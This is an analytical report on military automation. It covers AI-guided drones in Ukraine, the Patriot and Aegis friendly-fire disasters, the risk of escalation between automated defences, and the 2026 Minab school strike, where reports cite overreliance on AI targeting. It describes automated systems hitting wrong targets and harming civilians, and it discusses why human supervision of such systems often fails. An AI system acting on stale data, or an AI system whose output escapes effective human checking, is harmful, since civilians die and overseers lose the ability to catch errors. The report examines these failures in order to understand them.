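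Part of the apparent reversal comes from different definitions of an AI drone. The Institute for the Study of War didn't regard a drone that only locks on as fully AI-enabled, because it can't tell targets apart by itself, while Axe counts terminal guidance as AI. By the stricter standard, the revolution still hadn't clearly arrived in early 2026, when Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Mapping the MilTech War* that most front-line uses of AI were narrow functions and that humans kept control over lethal decisions. The phrase "task-level autonomy", which a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard used in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, describes the change well.

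It is still unclear how many of the 9 million drones carry guidance. "Dozens of units" could mean a few thousand drones or several hundred thousand. It is also hard to say how much guidance has changed the war. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credited drones with part of Ukraine's improved position but gave much more weight to better coordination between drones, infantry and artillery.

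### Russian drones

Russia fielded machine vision first, on the Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023, but had trouble with it. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that flies to a target its operators have chosen.

Another, more autonomous Russian drone reportedly navigates visually by the terrain, then detects, classifies and selects a target, and doesn't need an operator's permission to strike. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in tests, in groups of two to six. The drone is probably the V2U, which RBC-Ukraine described as close to mass production. If it works as reported, Russia has been using an autonomous weapon system in combat since at least 2025.

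Most of the recent news concerns navigation. In October 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported a warning from the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov that the long-range drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities can now compare the ground with stored pictures. This makes them less vulnerable to the jamming of satellite signals. Kryzhanivska's issue of December 5 reports that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with drones that had autonomous guidance. She adds that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, but that doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv did so.

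Kryzhanivska also reports that analysts warn Russia is using its recent daytime attacks with jet-powered drones to train and calibrate autonomous systems. Drones are more effective at night, but cameras take better pictures by day, which would give Russia a reason to attack in daylight if it wants training data for later attacks.

### What goes wrong after lock-on

**The tracker can jump to the wrong object.** Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The footage doesn't show why, but a drone would behave this way if its software lost the vehicle and locked on to something similar nearby. On a village street, such an error could send the drone into a family's car.

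The test that NPR watched was unlikely to reveal this fault, because there was little on the dirt road that the tracker could confuse with the single car. In a harder test, two similar vehicles would cross paths, or the target would disappear behind trees and come out next to another truck. Testers could count how often the square ends up on the wrong vehicle.

**The pilot can cancel an attack only while the link to the drone works.** Armies buy guidance because they expect that link to fail. An unguided drone that loses its link is also dangerous, since it still carries explosives and may come down anywhere, but it no longer pursues anyone.

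A longer lock-on range protects the drone from jamming, but it makes the problem worse by giving a bus more time to pull up beside the target. At 72 km/h, a drone that locks on from 500 metres hits 25 seconds later. From 1 km it takes 50 seconds, and from 3 km, the distance ZIR's system can fly by itself, it takes two and a half minutes.

**Soldiers may surrender or be wounded after a drone locks on.** CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who said he saw only drones, no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. A pilot with working video may notice that a soldier has raised his hands, dropped his weapon or stopped moving after a wound, but a tracker that follows a pattern in the image will keep following it. Developers would have to train software to recognise surrender, which would give soldiers an incentive to fake it. A force could reduce the risk of hitting such soldiers by using lock-on beyond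 the range of the pilot's link only against vehicles and guns, and by attacking individual soldiers only with drones that have a cable or a working signal.

**The target may be fake.** Both armies use inflatable tanks and dummy artillery, and lock-on software follows a decoy as well as a tank. CSIS is inconsistent about whether recognition software helps. Its summary says that AI counters decoys and camouflage, but its detailed discussion says that decoys confuse both algorithms and people, and that developers have to keep retraining their models. A Ukrainian developer told WhoWhatWhy that his company's system could already distinguish a truck, a decoy and a tank. That may be true for the decoys in its training data, but the Russians have good reason to replace them.

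The Fourth Law responds to worries about its drones by pointing out that humans select the targets. Azhnyuk told NPR that the modules are "just sort of calculators", no more likely to rebel than a warehouse of shells. He is right that a tracker has no goals, but all of these failures can happen without them.

### Drones that attack other drones

Ukraine also uses guidance against uncrewed targets. Interceptor drones ram Russian reconnaissance and attack drones or explode beside them. In 2024 Kateryna Chernohorenko, then a deputy defence minister, said these interceptors needed AI targeting too. Kostiuk and colleagues write that Ukraine turned to cheap interceptors because it couldn't keep firing expensive missiles at masses of cheap drones, and because jamming doesn't stop drones that are controlled through a cable or steer by their own cameras.

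There is less evidence of guidance on interceptors than on attack drones. 24 Kanal (2026) reported that in August 2026 the European company Alta Ares and the Ukrainian maker of the Bullet interceptor agreed to add software called Pixel Lock to the interceptor. Because this is only a plan, it doesn't show that the software has guided any interceptions.

An interceptor that picks the wrong target usually does less harm than an attack drone that makes the same mistake. Locking on to a bird wastes the interceptor, while an attack drone that locks on to the wrong van may kill everyone in it. Failing to attack is more serious for an interceptor. If it ignores a real Geran because the recognition score was slightly too low, the Geran may hit an apartment block. It therefore makes sense to let an interceptor attack at a lower score than a drone that hunts vehicles, and to require less human checking.

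Some risk remains. Ukrainian helicopter crews hunt Russian drones in the same sky, so an interceptor has to distinguish a helicopter from a Geran. Wreckage and interceptors that miss can also cause harm where they land. Testers should measure how often the software locks on to crewed aircraft and keep that figure separate from the software's other errors.

Guidance for the last seconds doesn't make an interceptor independent either, because it must reach the right part of the sky before its camera is of any use. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite communications service, disrupted the helicopter crews and jet interceptors that hunt Russian drones. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska.

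### Civilian harm

Drones endanger civilians near the front. Hilsum's *How drones and AI are turning the tide in Ukraine war* describes Kherson, where some people still live under the constant threat of drone strikes. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a 2024 Washington Post report that Russian drones were indiscriminately targeting civilians in the city.

Automated guidance was still rare in 2024, so people were probably flying most of those drones by live video. If so, the attacks are evidence of what operators chose to do or what their commanders ordered, rather than of software mistakes. A clear picture helps a pilot avoid civilians only if he wants to avoid them. If he means to attack them, better guidance would make him more likely to succeed.

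Guidance could reduce or increase accidental harm. A guided drone that hits its target leaves fewer stray explosives than five unguided ones that crash around it. But guidance has also spread from the trenches to roads far behind the front, where civilians and soldiers are more likely to use the same kinds of vehicle. Axe's article shows a drone about to hit a Russian van. Recognising a van doesn't show who is in it, and a smaller share of the vehicles that far from the front are presumably military.

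To settle the question, investigators would need to know how many civilians drones had killed, whether a pilot or the software was steering at the end, what the pilot could see when choosing the target, and whether the drone hit that target or another one. The explosion usually destroys the drone's computer. The pilot's video and a record of the lock-on would survive at the control station if the army kept them, but a recording that stops when the link fails would leave out the last seconds.

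## Automated defences, friendly fire and unintended escalation

An interceptor drone that mistook a Ukrainian helicopter for a Geran would repeat the kind of error American Patriot batteries made during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot's software sorted radar tracks by fixed rules and had no goals, and the US Army had trained its crews to trust the results.

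### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot's role in that war was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It was not assigned to engage aircraft, although a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, according to the report of a Pentagon advisory panel (Defense Science Board, 2005).

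The first friendly loss came in the early hours of 23 March, local time. A British Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an automatic radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, got no reply and fired. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. It identified several contributing problems:

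- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. A descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. An encrypted reply would have prevented the shot.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification check that all coalition aircraft used.
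- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the airspace.
- The Tornado followed the published return procedures, but their authors hadn't allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had deteriorated.

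Scharre (2016) notes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in a mode that required human approval. The approval added little protection because the crew had almost no evidence except what the software gave them.

After this loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that the software couldn't fire without a further human step. On 2 April that precaution failed. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot as an engineering psychologist, and describes what happened:

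1. Electromagnetic interference produced a radar track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
2. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the supposed missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

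Scharre treats the last step as a possible explanation, since Army investigators never established why the interceptor hit that aircraft. The earlier steps are clearer. The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, so they fired when the officer had only ordered them to get ready.

### More than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile

The Patriots carried out only 11 engagements during the war, and two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. The error rate looks much lower when measured per sortie, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each of the nine Iraqi missiles. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000.

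If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had still shot down two friendly aircraft, only about 0.2% of engagements would have been mistakes. The Defense Science Board similarly said that a largely automatic system, with operators who trusted it, would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies crowded with friendly aircraft. It also found that the encrypted identification system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

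Hawley traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A force fighting a nuclear war might reasonably accept a high risk of mistakes, and it would meet few airliners or returning bombers at that altitude. Hawley had warned about automatic operation in a 1992 paper, but the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience. After 2003 it taught crews to question the software's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors kept occurring in tests.

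### Aegis and Iran Air 655

Hawley describes the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Aegis, which controls the radars and missiles on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, gives commanders finer control over automation. A ship's officers can write rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine, based on a tracked object's speed, altitude, heading and identification signals. One rule might only alert the crew, while another might let the system fire automatically at a fast, low object heading for the ship.

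Finer control doesn't help if the crew misunderstand the system's output. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off and flew towards it. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. The ship shot down the airliner about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

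The airliner would probably have survived if the crew firing on it had trusted the machine's data more, but less trust might have saved the Tornado. Crews therefore need to know which outputs are reliable in the conditions they face.

Poor display design, as well as human error, contributed to the 1988 disaster. The ship's large displays didn't show altitude, so staff had to read it from small monitors during the battle. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in military procurement and software development contribute to accidents, uses both the Vincennes and the Patriot as cases. It also describes how the Navy first blamed the crew for the USS McCain's fatal collision in 2017, and later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software.

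Aegis has not ended friendly fire either. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected.

### How two defensive systems could start a fight

An accident between opposing systems could grow much faster, because each system's reaction would set off the other's. In the invented example below, Blue's drones meet a Red warship, and every rule is meant to be defensive.

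| Time | Event | Rule behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | Red's radar locks on to a Blue drone | Track anything that comes close to the ship |
| 2 seconds | The drone jams the radar | Jam any radar that locks on |
| 5 seconds | Red shoots down the drone | Treat jamming near the ship as an attack |
| 8 seconds | A second drone fires at Red's radar | Return fire if the group loses an aircraft |
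| 12 seconds | Red fires at every Blue drone in range | Destroy the source of any incoming missile |

A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to understand the situation can't stop this sequence. Red keeps its rules secret, so even if Blue tested its drones thoroughly, it could only test them against a guess at those rules.

A slower, one-sided version happened in Iraq the day after the Tornado was lost. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot thought the radar belonged to an enemy missile battery and destroyed it, killing nobody. A human decided to fire, and the pilot and the Patriot crew answered to the same command, which could sort out the mistake afterwards.

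Both sides' rules determine whether such an exchange dies out. Suppose Blue fires an average of *a* shots for each Red shot, and Red fires *b* for each Blue shot. Each full exchange then multiplies the number of shots by *ab*. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.6, *ab* is 0.9 and the firing fades. If *b* is 0.8 instead, *ab* is 1.2 and the firing grows. At four seconds per exchange, the firing would be about 15 times as heavy after one minute. Each side's engineers know only their own system's value, so they can't calculate *ab*.

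Physical weapons would slow a runaway exchange between automated defences, because missiles take time to arrive, launchers run out of missiles, and ships are often far apart. Cyber and electronic attacks have fewer of these limits, so a runaway exchange involving them seems more plausible than one with missiles alone.

Scharre's broader argument is about how much harm a system can do between when it starts to fail and when someone corrects it. That depends on its weapons, its speed, how long it takes anyone to intervene, and how many copies are in use at once, since copies share faults. Scharre expects some failures in complex systems whose parts react quickly to each other, however good the testing is, because nobody can test every combination of conditions. A human operator is then useful mainly for stopping the system before it fires a second or third wrong shot.

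The Patriot record partly supports this argument. People intervened after the Tornado was shot down, but their first fix contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 ten days later. The friendly fire stopped after the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. By then Iraq had stopped launching missiles at them, so nobody learned whether the restriction would have led to deaths. Hawley is more pessimistic than Scharre about supervision and considers it unreasonable to expect people to watch a complex automated system reliably for hours and intervene at the right moment.

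### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets provide the best measurements of automated systems reacting to each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost almost a tenth of its value within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The timeline comes from a joint report by the two US market regulators, which Scharre uses as a source.

| New York time | Event |
| --- | --- |
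| 2:32 p.m. | A large investor's program starts selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 p.m. | High-frequency traders, which had been buying, start selling as well |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but end up with only about 200 more than they started with |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops futures trading for five seconds |
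| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and futures prices stabilise and then recover |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The selling program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When other programs passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the selling program sold faster. The sale took about 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken several hours. Each program could follow its instructions correctly and still make the fall worse.

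The cause of the crash remains disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a regulator said his conduct was at least significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Independent researchers attribute the crash to several causes. If manipulation did contribute, the crash is a closer parallel to war, because an enemy has a motive to provoke a predictable system.

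The analogy does not extend to remedies. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, and after the 2010 crash the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. But no shared authority can halt two navies, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the markets' circuit breakers.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explored these risks in a wargame. The game set China against the United States and its allies in a future conflict where AI and autonomous systems were widely used. Players could change how much autonomy their systems had, and some did so to signal resolve.

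The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, describes the moves in the game. On its AI's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. After the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a large missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which then withdrew.

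RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves is stronger evidence of a different danger, that people misread what the other side's machines are doing. Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour was unacceptable, not because two programs had exchanged fire in seconds. RAND describes the study as exploratory, and one game can't show how often such a crisis would escalate, since different players might have ignored the destroyer.

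Later work hasn't settled the matter. In October 2025 a panel at Stanford's Hoover Institution discussed how AI could stabilise or escalate a US-China crisis. Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) describes playing on the Chinese side in a wargame about Taiwan. As ships and aircraft crowded the area, the naval commander asked to turn on an AI-enabled defence because the situation was becoming too complex for people to process. That is a believable reason to automate, but people are also least able to check what the system does in such a situation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report running a game with AI models as the players, in which two nuclear powers avoided war.

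### Whether uncrewed losses calm a crisis

Automation could also make escalation less likely, because a government has less reason to retaliate when nobody has died. RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and most of the equipment at risk is uncrewed, and most likely when machines decide and people are at risk.

The June 2019 crisis between the United States and Iran supports this. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. It is hard to imagine him making the same decision if Iran had killed an American crew.

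But the same reasoning may encourage people to attack uncrewed equipment. In RAND's game, China may have seen the cargo ship and the aircraft as low-risk targets, and the response killed a submarine crew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten incidents a year each have a 10% chance of escalating. If uncrewed equipment halves that chance but triples the number of incidents, the expected number of escalations rises from 1 to 1.5 a year. Losing only machines probably makes each incident less dangerous, but the overall effect also depends on how many more incidents there are.

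### Safeguards and their evidence

**Limits on place and time** reduce the number of things a faulty system can hit. After the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. An American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells near bases automatically creates a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft, and a person still has to approve each engagement. But such a zone protects only aircraft that the system recognises as friendly, and the Patriot system didn't recognise the Tornado. A time limit doesn't depend on recognition. If a faulty drone attacks something every ten minutes, a 30-minute limit stops it after about three attacks, but 100 drones with the same fault would still make about 300 attacks in total.

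**Automatic stand-down** has the strongest support from measured results. In 2010, futures prices stopped falling after a five-second trading pause, but the evidence is limited because some individual shares kept falling. In war, an enemy could deliberately trigger a pause and attack during it. A safer version would stop the system from returning fire at ships and aircraft but still let it intercept incoming missiles. The loss of the F/A-18 also suggests that a system leaving standby should start in a mode that requires approval for each shot.

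**Hotlines** are too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds, but they could keep leaders from deliberately continuing it. However, leaders may not believe what the other side tells them. Scharre discusses a night in 1983 when a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles. Moscow could have called Washington, but the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one. A call would help more if the caller could quickly offer evidence, such as a log of the weapon's commands, or visibly pull back forces.

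The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement barred American and Soviet warships from simulating attacks on each other by aiming their weapons. People often credit it with reducing dangerous encounters, though relations between the two countries were also improving at the time. A similar agreement for automated weapons could set minimum distances and forbid firing in response to a radar lock alone. Each side could publish these rules without revealing its software, and the other could test its own systems against them before their forces meet at sea.

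## Finding the cause of a wrong strike: the school in Minab

British investigators could explain why a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003 because they knew what the crew's display had shown, which identification codes the battery lacked and how the Army had trained its crews. The public has no such account of the US missile strike that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on the first morning of the 2026 war. It was the deadliest reported strike of that war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). Most of the published evidence points to an out-of-date intelligence record. It is much less clear why nobody corrected it in time, and whether AI made a correction less likely.

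### The strike and the death toll

On 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school during classes, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the provincial governor put the time at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Satellite images taken the following week showed most of the school in rubble. Experts quoted in an earlier Inquirer article said the tight pattern of damage was consistent with a targeted strike.

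The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Earlier figures were higher. Iranian health officials and state media gave at least 175 in the first week, and in late March the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited a reported 168 in an OHCHR statement (2026). The later counts are probably better, because the prosecutor's breaks the dead down by group and the investigators' total nearly matches it. In the prosecutor's count, 73 of the 120 pupils were boys, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

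The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, on a site that had once been part of the navy's base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that nearby watchtowers had been removed. Officials told the newspaper that the building hadn't always been a school, and it wasn't clear when the school had opened. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a fair amount of public information showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. An analyst who compared old and new images would have had good reason to doubt that the building was still military.

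### What the inquiries have found

President Trump at first blamed Iran, but Iran has no Tomahawk missiles. By mid-March the United States had opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Investigators preliminarily found that US Central Command had used target coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The agency's database still listed the school as part of the base.

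In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to three sources (retold in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

The full report has been slow to appear. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, but Central Command then held on to it, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covers the growing pressure in Congress to publish. The separate intelligence review that normally follows such a strike was late, according to the Jerusalem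 Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, while Crust News says that nobody had ordered it. Even if the general was thorough, the command that carried out the strike should not control when the findings come out.

In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections. According to Crust News' account of that story, investigators had nearly finished the report months earlier and blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. There was still no public sign of the report in early December.

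In March the International Commission of Jurists called for an investigation of the strike as a potential war crime (ICJ, 2026). In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it didn't consider the mission's report credible. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) summarises the finding as a reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

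Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the idea that it was hit by accident during an attack on the base. By this account, the planners meant to hit the building, but they didn't necessarily know it was a school, and a finding of reckless verification suggests that they didn't.

AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission also found a war crime in a strike on a sports facility the same day. Rona explains that the problem there was the choice of a weapon that scatters fragments over a wide area. Investigators of that strike would need the list of weapons that planners considered, whereas for Minab they mostly need the history of one database entry.

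### Whether AI contributed

No public evidence shows that an AI program chose the school or misidentified it. Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed "human error in wartime". Semafor's sources also blamed people.

Two accounts, however, suggest that AI contributed to the error. Klare calls AI's role unclear but also writes that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Bloomberg's description of the unpublished report mentions "overreliance on AI". This description deserves more weight than the officials' early comments because it reflects months of investigation, but the phrase could mean several things. Staff may have skipped a check because the platform ranked the target highly, trusted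 a summary written by a language model, or assumed that anything on the list had already passed review.

These accounts can be reconciled. If the database entry was wrong and the Maven Smart System copied it into a ranked list, the software repeated a human error and may have made people less likely to catch it by making it look more authoritative.

A poor detector is a less likely explanation. The database already described the building as part of a base, so nobody needed to recognise it in an image to put it on a target list. Air Force Times mentions the strike alongside the Pentagon's figures for Maven's accuracy, but those figures measure how well Maven recognises objects in images.

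### Separating the possible causes

Each possible cause would leave a different trace. The last column covers only what is public.

| Possible cause | Trace it would leave | Evidence on Minab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile went astray | Programmed coordinates compared with the point of impact | Against: the damage fits an aimed strike, and the UN mission rejected an accidental hit |
| Model error | Detection logs with the image, label, score and model version | None |
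| Stale data | Dates of the target file, its newest image and its last check | Strong: the preliminary US finding, plus images of the separate school |
| Weak review | Evidence each reviewer opened, and for how long; dismissed alerts | Fairly strong: CNN's sources on the ignored alerts. Review times are secret |
| Haste | Times of nomination, approval and launch; targets per reviewer | Some: the sources' word "expediency", but no timings |
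| Overreliance on AI | The software's recommendation, and any check against other evidence | Reportedly in the unpublished report, without public details |
| Command policy | Rules on the age of intelligence; orders waiving checks; staff numbers | Little: the rules in force for this target are secret |

Investigators can test which causes mattered by replaying the decision and changing one thing at a time, which traces alone can't show. If the label came from the database, a perfect truck detector would not have helped. If reviewers reject the target as soon as they see a current photograph, stale data mattered. If they approve it from the old file even with no deadline, haste was not the main problem. Reviewers will recognise Minab by now, so a fair replay would use similar files on less famous sites, mixed in with valid targets.

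Several changes might each have saved the school, so investigators can't sensibly divide the blame into percentages that add up to 100. Correcting the database would probably have been enough, and so would acting on an alert or requiring a recent image before any target went forward.

The missiles struck in the opening hours of the war, and the target was a fixed building rather than a mobile rocket launcher, so planners had probably picked it before the war. If so, "expediency" refers to decisions made over days or weeks, and commanders could have allowed more time without losing the target.

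Checking the alerts might not have taken long. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a force has 1,000 target files, 20 of them for sites that are no longer military. Alerts appear on 18 of those 20 and on another 200 files that are still valid. At 15 minutes each, checking all 218 takes about 55 hours, or less than three hours for 20 people. If the checkers catch 90% of the outdated files they look at, they remove about 16 of the 20 wrong targets.

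An alert about old intelligence doesn't require AI, since a program only has to compare two dates. If CNN's sources are right, this part of the platform worked and people overrode it. A platform could refuse to send a target forward until someone attaches a new image, though a commander in a hurry might then demand a way to bypass this.

### Why the software's part is hard to reconstruct

Outsiders worked out quite quickly what hit the school. They had videos and satellite pictures, and they knew that only one country in the war fires Tomahawks. This evidence doesn't show what happened on an analyst's screen in Florida, Qatar or anywhere else. The UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev.

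Even an investigator with full clearance can't rerun an old version of a model if nobody kept it. Developers retrain detection models often, and the Pentagon is replacing the language model inside Maven. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so a sensible summary from a rerun doesn't prove that the original was sensible.

Once staff correct the school's database entry, a replay will use the corrected version unless someone saved the earlier one. Investigators therefore need a copy of the database as it stood before the strike, along with the model, its settings, any typed requests and what the screen showed.

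These records are small enough that storage is a poor reason not to keep them. At one gigabyte per target, records on 13,000 targets would take up 13 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Copies of a language model would take more room, and a supplier may refuse to hand them over. A contract could instead require the supplier to keep every version the force has used for targeting.

Responsibility is also spread across organisations. In a case like Minab, one agency maintains the database, a company builds the platform, another supplies the language model, and a military command reviews and approves the targets. Each can hold records that the others lack, and each has a reason to blame the error on somebody else's part of the process.

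### Who answers for the strike

Some critics argue that this creates an accountability gap. Suppose a developer's program lists a school as a base because a database labels it as one. The developer has delivered what the contract required, the analyst has trusted an official record, and the commander has trusted the analyst. Each has contributed a little, and perhaps none had both the knowledge and the control needed to fairly punish them for 156 deaths. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of this argument in 2007 about fully autonomous weapons, where no person selects the particular target.

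The usual reply is that the commander stays responsible under existing law. Commanders decide whether to use the software, how many people check its output and how fast the work goes. They can also refuse to attack. A program can't hold a legal duty, so adding software to the process doesn't relieve anyone of theirs.

This reply is right about who has the duty, but having a duty doesn't guarantee that anyone will face consequences. Criminal law generally looks at what a person knew or recklessly ignored, so an honest and reasonable mistake may not be a crime. That was true long before AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the US, planners had wrongly located a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others,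 which is some accountability but not a criminal trial.

AI could widen the gap by making bad beliefs look reasonable. An officer who attacks a school on a hunch is plainly at fault, while one who follows a program that the whole force uses has a better excuse. But software can also weaken excuses if it keeps records. A log showing that an officer saw a warning that the intelligence was ten years old and dismissed it in two seconds would be strong evidence of recklessness. No such log would have existed in 1999. Armed forces therefore partly control the gap through the records they keep and whom they let read them.

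### How well armed forces record civilian harm

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm, and it later set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help commands carry it out. In 2025, under Hegseth, it moved to close the centre and the policy office behind the plan. In a September 2026 resolution to impeach Hegseth, Representative Thomas Massie noted that the school strike came after Hegseth moved to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements, according to Crust News.

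The order of events doesn't prove that the cuts contributed. Investigators would have to establish whether the staff lost to the cuts used to check target files for schools and hospitals, and whether anyone at Central Command still did so in February. The cuts do more obvious damage after a strike, when somebody has to collect reports of deaths, compare them with flight records and report the findings to the people who maintain the target lists.

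Britain reported killing or injuring more than 4,000 fighters in its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, but acknowledged only one civilian death. That ratio is hard to believe, and probably reflects the proof that the Ministry of Defence demanded more than the effects of the bombing. In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm as Britain plans more autonomous targeting. The criticism is fair because a force that rarely finds civilian deaths can't tell whether new software causes more of them.

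Independent groups supply some of the missing information. The table uses totals from Airwars, and the last column is calculated from them. The 2026 death toll comes from HRANA, an Iranian human rights group.

| Campaign | Targets | Civilians killed | Deaths per 100 targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lebanon, first day of escalation, 2024 | 1,600 | at least 271 | about 17 |
| Iran, June 2025 | 900 | over 200 | about 22 |
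| Yemen, 2025 | over 1,000 | at least 258 | about 26 |
| Iran, first 100 hours, 2026 | about 4,000 | over 1,100 | about 28 |

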